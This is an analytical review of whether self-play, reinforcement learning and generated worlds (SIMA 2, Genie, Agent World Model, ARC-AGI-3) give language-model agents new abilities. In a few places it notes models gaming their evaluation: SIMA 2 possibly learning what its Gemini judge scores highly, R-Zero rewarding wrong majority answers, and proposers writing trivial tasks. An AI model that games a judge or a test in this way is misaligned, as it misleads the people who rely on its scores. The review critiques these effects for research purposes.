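Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problems A and B 5% of the time each, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

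The study found this pattern in several families of language model, with several training algorithms. It reports that the base model could already produce all the lines of reasoning the trained model used, and could also solve some problems the trained model no longer could. These models were trained on existing problem sets, not by self-play. But the main results for SPIRAL, Absolute Zero and SPADE measure success on a single attempt (sometimes averaged over many), so they can't rule out the same explanation.

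Pass@k is limited evidence that a model already has an ability. With enough attempts, a program that typed at random would produce every proof without being able to do mathematics. A model can also reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. An ability can therefore be "already present" to different degrees, and one that appears once in 256 attempts isn't very useful until something makes it reliable.

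*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments with meaningless rewards. It reports that correct rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 29.1 points on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, and that random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the model any mathematics. Llama and OLMo2, models from other developers, improved little or got worse.

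Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the clipping rule in the training algorithm strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the model had already seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new test that it couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. A third view is that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that strong models of any family can benefit.

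Part of the gain may also come from starting scores that understate the models' ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's base models do much worse when questions use the official chat format, so training can raise their scores just by teaching them the format. The version already trained to follow instructions gained very little. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that Qwen-Math's starting score depends heavily on how the question is presented, and finds that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

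*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) attributes these results to behaviours the starting model can already produce. If the model sometimes does something useful in response to a prompt, a random reward will sometimes reinforce it. The paper also reports training a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

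Gains from self-play also seem to depend somewhat on the model family. Absolute Zero gained about 10 points with Qwen2.5-7B-Coder but 3.2 with Llama3.1-8B. SPADE's experiments used only Qwen models. In SPIRAL, however, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B gained about as little as the instruction-tuned Llama, so a model's earlier training seems to explain the differences at least as well as its family does.

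Defenders can point out that the gains depend on the kind of training. SPIRAL's model got no benefit from training against a random opponent, which amounts to a nearly random reward, and got worse when trained against fixed ones. Training on a fixed set of environments improved SPADE's largest model by only 1.2 points, compared with 8.1 for the full system. Meaningless rewards therefore can't explain these gains. But the objection could still hold, since a well-matched curriculum may just be better at drawing out what a model already knows.

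The clearest evidence of new ability comes from *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). Its method first uses repeated attempts to identify problems at or beyond the edge of what the base model can solve. A teacher then gives guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning makes the new ways of reasoning reliable. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, which suggests that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves, at least as measured by pass@256. But the new ideas came from the teacher, so the result isn't evidence that a model can find them by playing against itself.

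The amount of experience matters too. SPIRAL used 400 updates of 128 samples each, or about 51,000 samples, while the hide-and-seek agents needed more than 100 million games to learn to use and defend against ramps. So little tic-tac-toe and poker is unlikely to have taught a network to reason from scratch. The evidence suggests that these short runs mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Much longer runs might do more if the model kept improving.

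### Why the loops run down

So far, longer self-play training has often made language models worse. In a system called R-Zero, one copy of a model writes mathematics problems and another solves them. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy peaked in round 4, levelled off, and began to decline in round 9. R-Zero has no outside check on its answers and treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so it rewards that answer even when it is wrong.

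Wang and colleagues tried to predict the decline by measuring how much each round's data differed from the last. They train a small language model on the problems and answers of round t − 1, then calculate

C(t) = average loss on round t − average loss on round t − 1.

The loss is higher for text that the small model predicts less accurately. If the loss averages 1.2 on the old data and 1.5 on the new, C is 0.3, and the new round contains something unfamiliar. C is 0 if the loss averages 1.2 on both. In the R-Zero run, C reached zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to fall in round 9.

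This could be a useful warning, but C measures novelty more than learnability. Random text would also get a high C because it is hard to predict, although there is nothing to learn from it. The stopping rule ends training once C has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds, which prevents the decline but doesn't produce further progress.

Other systems have had similar problems. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to write trivial programs that return their input. SPIRAL's gains began to level off with longer training. In Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to stop improving on the kinds of task it trained on after about 200 steps, though the larger models kept improving.

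They argue that a model can improve by writing problems, solving them and judging its own answers, even though everything it learns from was in some sense already in its weights. Their explanation is that some things are much easier to do in one direction than the other. A model can easily write a program and run it on an input, but working back from the output to an input may be very hard. Absolute Zero's abduction tasks depend on this difference. Solving them turns facts that the model could have reached only by a long calculation into patterns it can use directly.

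To say how much there is to learn, Liu and colleagues consider all the predictive models P that a learner of limited size and computing time could use, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the model's description, and the second term is the part of the data X that remains unpredictable. Both terms are small for trivial data, while for noise the description is short but nearly all of the data remains unpredictable. Useful data needs a long description because it contains a lot of structure the learner can discover. The balance between the two terms depends on the learner, so a problem that is effectively noise for a small model may be instructive for a larger one.

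A loop will therefore stall if the problems stay the same while the solver improves, or if they become too hard for a model of fixed size. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues recommend improving the proposer and the judge along with the solver, giving the model more capacity as it learns, and bringing in information from outside. They treat all three as necessary, which seems too strong as a general rule. AlphaZero improved greatly with a network of fixed size and no outside data, although the rules of Go gave it a perfect judge and an endless supply of hard positions.

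The case for outside information is stronger for language models. When SPADE's designer worked without outside documents, it wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, and the agent's results peaked after about 111 of 400 updates. With the documents, SPADE's results were still at their best late in the run. Even so, its designer can't write an environment more complex than the underlying model can express. People also wrote most of the documents, so SPADE kept improving partly by taking in more human knowledge.

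## Generated worlds and task environments for pretrained agents

SPADE's model wrote its own practice environments, but they were all text puzzles or sets of simulated tools. Larger projects also start with a pretrained model but have it practise in a wider range of environments, which can include commercial video games, 3D worlds generated by a neural network, and thousands of small software systems.

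Training on human data teaches a model about campfires, ramps and tools, but that isn't enough for it to act reliably in a virtual world. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team tested ordinary Gemini models on tasks in ten virtual worlds, which the models controlled with a keyboard and mouse. Even after the team put considerable work into the prompts, the small Flash-Lite model succeeded in 3.2% of attempts and the larger Pro model in 7.0%.

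### Learning to act in video games

Google DeepMind trained SIMA 2, a Gemini Flash-Lite model, to play video games. It sees only the video a human player would see, and it responds with key presses, mouse movements and text. According to the company's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), the previous version learned more than 600 simple skills, such as "climb the ladder". But it couldn't reason in words or hold a conversation.

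Most of the training data came from people. In some recordings, one person gave instructions and another carried them out. Gemini Pro added written reasoning and dialogue to a small set of recordings, which taught the agent to connect words with actions. The team then trained the agent with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. People had suggested most of these tasks too.

In the worlds it trained in, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced human players. It also beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each of two games kept out of training, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 types of Minecraft task, while SIMA 1 completed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

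People new to these games succeeded at roughly 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The team suggests that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching this level. The team could count only people's first attempts, because after two or three tasks they had worked out how the game functioned. SIMA 2 has a short memory and needed further training to improve substantially, so its initial performance was much closer to people's than its speed of learning was.

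Training on games also made the model worse at other things. The team compared it with the original Gemini model on three standard tests:

| Test | Change after imitating recordings | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These are percentages of the original score. The team calls the losses minor, but losing almost a fifth of a science score seems more serious. The losses occurred even though the team had mixed Gemini's original training data with the game data to prevent them. SPIRAL's models got better at mathematics after playing games, but they practised by writing out reasoning, which is much closer than pressing keys to what a mathematics test requires. Practice in more worlds can therefore make an agent more capable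 in those worlds while making it less capable at other tasks.

### Setting and scoring its own tasks

After this training, SIMA 2 can practise in a new game without human recordings. It repeats three steps:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current state of the game and proposes something the agent could probably do from there. It can concentrate on skills the agent is bad at.
2. The agent attempts the task, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores it from 0 to 100. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 counts as success.
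3. The agent trains on its scored attempts.

This resembles Absolute Zero, which could check answers exactly with Python. No exact check exists for a video of someone gathering berries, so the team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of recordings.

The team first tested the scoring and training on a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, such as going to sleep in the shelter. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it succeeded at all of them and scored higher on average than people with hours of experience in the game. But the same kind of Gemini model provided both the training reward and the final scores, so SIMA 2 may have improved partly by learning what that model scores highly.

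A second experiment used the full method, including the task setter. The team then gave the agent step-by-step instructions for progressing through the game. It got much further than SIMA 2 had before this practice and built a shelter within an hour. This is better evidence than a high score from a judge, because the agent had to build the shelter in the game. People still chose the order of the steps, so the experiment shows that the agent learned new skills but not that it could plan its own way through ASKA.

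### Worlds drawn frame by frame

Even a large collection of commercial games is finite. Clune had suggested that a neural network might be a universal simulator that could produce any kind of environment. DeepMind's closest attempt is Genie. It is a world model, a network that predicts how a world will change and how an agent's actions will affect it.

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes the version that SIMA 2 used. This version takes a written description and generates a world that a person or agent can move through, at 24 frames per second. It computes each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the latest action, without a stored map or 3D model. To keep a building the same when someone turns back to it, the network has to refer to frames from before they turned away. Errors build up, but the worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and the network's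 visual memory goes back about one minute. Users can also type in events, such as a change of weather or a new character.

The SIMA Team used Genie 3 for what it calls the first preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, for example by finding a lollipop in a candy store. The team then tested it in natural scenes, where one task was to reach a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the held-out tasks, so what the agent learned worked in very different scenery. But nearly all the tasks involved finding something and going to it, so the transfer was narrower than the term "universal world model" might suggest.

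Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that agents can perform only a limited range of actions in Genie 3, and that accurately simulating several independent agents in one world is still an unsolved problem. Genie 3 can therefore supply new places much more easily than it can supply the competing agents that most versions of the argument about richer worlds depend on.

Computation is another constraint. A public version released in January 2026 allowed only 60 seconds in each world because generating it in real time takes so much computing power, according to Mynavi News' *Google DeepMind、生成AIの次段階「ワールドモデル」を体験できる研究プロトタイプ公開* (2026). The hide-and-seek agents needed 31.7 billion time steps to learn ramp defence. If Genie 3 had to draw one frame for each step, a single copy would take about 42 years. Many copies could run in parallel, but generated worlds suit agents that already know a lot and need relatively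 little practice.

DeepMind announced Genie 4 in October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4* reports that it adds sound, lets users edit the world freely while it runs, and can generate people who talk and respond. Scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, which the newspaper calls double the previous limit. That previous limit fits Genie 3's one-minute memory better than the several minutes of consistency that DeepMind claimed for it in 2025. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that details can still drift. It also reports that DeepMind says such worlds could train agents like SIMA, but this is still a plan. The generated people might eventually serve as co-players, but users steer them with prompts, which makes them very different from rivals that learn.

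### Software worlds by the thousand

Most environments for language-model agents simulate the things those agents work with, including websites, code and databases, rather than physical scenery. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of generating them automatically. In symbolic synthesis, the environment is a program or another explicit set of rules. In neural synthesis, a network predicts what happens next, as Genie does with images and other models do with text. Programs give more reliable feedback, but networks can produce a wider range of situations.

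*Agent World Model* (2026) takes the symbolic approach. Its pipeline imitates the steps of software development to produce 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. Each environment is a working program with its own database, and the agent uses it through a standard set of tools. Many separate copies can run at once, so an agent can make many attempts that don't affect one another. Agents trained in these environments did better on outside tests than agents trained in environments simulated by a language model.

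Language models can also write whole games. In *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro turns a short description into a single JavaScript file, and a script checks that the game runs and gives the same results when repeated. On a computer with four graphics processors, agents trained from scratch could make over a million decisions per second. Generating environments this way takes far less work than having engineers write each one by hand. But 24 of the games are copies of existing ones, and the variants include Breakout with three balls, so the project mostly shows that people can now build and change games quickly. It doesn't show that a model can keep inventing worlds that teach something new.

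The number of environments isn't all that matters, because an agent learns only from those at a suitable difficulty. The reason is easy to see in GRPO, a popular training algorithm that Li and colleagues describe. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm gives each attempt i an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

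Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task, however elaborate its environment is. When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of attempts succeed, σ² equals p(1 − p), the learnability score that Rutherford and colleagues proposed for choosing levels.

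### Does a larger number of environments help?

*Agent World Model* tests this most directly, by training agents on different numbers of environments and measuring their performance on outside tests:

- Training on 10 environments made performance much worse, probably because the agent adapted too closely to them.
- Training on 100 brought large gains.
- Training on 526 brought further gains.

These results support the view that an agent needs to train in many environments before its skills transfer. The first result is especially relevant to the argument about richer worlds, since even a pretrained model can become less general if it trains in too few environments. But three data points are too few to tell how far the improvement would continue, and the last one used only about half of the available environments.

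The curve also doesn't separate the number of environments from their variety, because going from 100 to 526 adds both. Separating them would require comparing, say, 500 versions of one online shop with 500 unrelated programs. The study provides a small clue, because agents trained on its environments beat agents trained on the same number from a rival method, EnvScaler, on two tests. The kind of environment therefore matters as well as the number, but this comparison doesn't show whether variety, difficulty or fewer errors made the difference.

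SPADE provides the clearest evidence on difficulty. A designer that didn't adapt to the agent made the agent worse, even though its environments were varied. Li and colleagues say in their survey that researchers have good methods for checking whether a generated environment works correctly, but have done much less to measure its diversity, complexity or realism. Without such measures, it's difficult to say what "more varied" means. They list scaling laws for environments as future work.

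An agent's performance also depends on its starting model and on any models it learned from. *Agent-World* (2026) tests its agents on an unusually broad set of 23 benchmarks, including competition mathematics, programming and web search. But before reinforcement learning, those agents learned to imitate 40,000 recorded attempts by another model, a version of Doubao-Seed-1.8. Any gain over the original model therefore combines the effect of the environments with the effect of this imitation.

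### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

A good test of general ability would put an agent in interactive worlds it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tries to do this with turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions, so it has to experiment to infer the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

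The score rewards efficiency. For each completed level, it is

(human actions / model actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Halving the number of actions can quadruple the score, so a model whose efficiency improves steadily will appear to improve suddenly.

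The best score at release was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, as The Decoder reported. Later models did far better in the standard test:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The second, third and fourth of these scores come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, which also notes that people reliably score above 90%. GPT-6 Astra's result came in September, six months after the benchmark's release. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking what was happening.

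This kind of transfer is much harder than any that agents trained from scratch showed in the earlier experiments. OpenAI Five couldn't play Dota heroes it hadn't trained with, let alone work out a game with unknown rules. But the games in ARC-AGI-3 are all abstract puzzles, and none has opponents that learn.

### The same model with a better memory

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize tested it with a different harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model keep notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

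The difference was largest when the model did less reasoning at each step. At the medium setting, switching from the standard harness to the other raised its score from 38.6% to 98.4% with no additional training.

OpenAI had already noticed this effect with the previous model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to retained reasoning and compaction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a new score of 38.3%, compared with 7.8% in the official test. The new score is nearly five times the official one, so OpenAI's "tripled" may refer to a different set of games.

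François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers such settings fair if all users can access them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. In an experiment with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness whose designers had done the part of the work that required general intelligence. The model scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

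*The Trinity* (2026) claims that software can develop better harnesses by practising in generated worlds. The system groups tasks by the abilities they require and builds simplified worlds for each group. It keeps a world only if a test agent does moderately well in it, and otherwise adjusts the difficulty. It then uses successes and failures in these worlds to improve how the harness handles memory, planning and other functions. The team reports that average performance rose by 34 points on 28 training benchmarks and by 26 points on 18 unseen ones.

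If those gains hold up, they are impressive evidence that practice in generated worlds can help elsewhere. But the underlying model stays fixed throughout, so the practice improves how software uses the model's existing abilities. The gains don't show that a network can learn to think by training in such worlds.

### Why the rise is hard to explain

The rise on the standard harness could have several causes. The newer models may have had more pretraining, more reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, or more practice in interactive environments. Their developers may also have trained them on puzzles much like those in the benchmark. To attribute the rise to richer environments, we would need to compare two versions of a model that differed only in their training environments. *Agent World Model* makes this kind of comparison on a small scale, but companies don't disclose enough about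 their leading models for outsiders to do the same.

ARC Prize attributes Claude Opus 5's gain to stronger logical reasoning but doesn't identify the training that produced it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic hasn't explained the gain and that it developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. Anthropic could have rewarded the model for exploring and finding rules in similar games without using the actual test.

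Guanghan Ning's private benchmark Witness, which also consists of interactive puzzle games, gives some reason to suspect this. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on data from the same genre, but the results can't show what data Anthropic used.

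Even if Ning is right, environments would have helped, since practice in one set of puzzle games would have improved performance in others. But developers would have chosen puzzle games because they knew people would test agents on them. This gives little support to the idea that a sufficiently rich world produces general ability without a hand-made curriculum.

### Will better environments speed up progress?

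Ngo suggested in 2020 that a lack of suitable environments might eventually hold AI back. The current dispute is about the near term. Some people argue that companies have put more computing power into reinforcement learning but trained in poor environments, because good ones are hard to obtain quickly. They expect progress to jump above its existing trend once companies have good environments.

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, considered this unlikely in 2025. It expected better environments to contribute substantially to progress over the following year or two, but thought they had also driven much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the trend already included their effect. Progress stays on trend only because new advances keep arriving, many of which seem exceptional to the people working on them. Redwood Research counted only about two advances in the previous 20 years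 that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale and, perhaps, large-scale pretraining on text.

Defenders of the other view can reply that companies have only recently begun to take environments seriously. Redwood Research answers that the extra effort will come from other work that was nearly as useful, and that companies have always shifted their priorities like this. This seems right as a default, but only if environments aren't a much better investment than the alternatives. Redwood Research admits that they could be, but says public evidence doesn't show that they are.

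Redwood Research's cost estimates suggest that companies could spend much more on environments. If an agent makes 100 to 1,000 attempts at a hard programming task, at 10 cents to a dollar each, training on that task costs 10 to 1,000 dollars, and it could make sense to spend a similar amount on building the environment. A billion dollars would pay for ten million environments at 100 dollars each, or 100,000 at 10,000 dollars each. Redwood Research expects the growing supply of environments to drive part of AI progress for a while, since companies need time to buy so many and learn to build them.

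The most serious challenge to Redwood Research's view is that AI systems might build the environments themselves. Better systems could then write better environments, which would train still better systems. Redwood Research accepts that this could accelerate progress, but expects the effect to grow gradually, because AI systems will help people build environments long before they can do it alone. In 2025 it thought AI systems would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly by themselves, and guessed they might need about three more years before they could.

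*Agent World Model* and *PlayTrain* show that language models can now write working environments in large numbers, so part of this process has started. Neither project shows that these environments match what a skilled engineer would build for a difficult programming task. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores doesn't settle the dispute either, because the benchmark's scoring exaggerates steady gains in efficiency and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the rise came from environments. Better evidence would be a series of models, each trained in environments that the previous one wrote, whose performance on unrelated tests improved faster with each generation.
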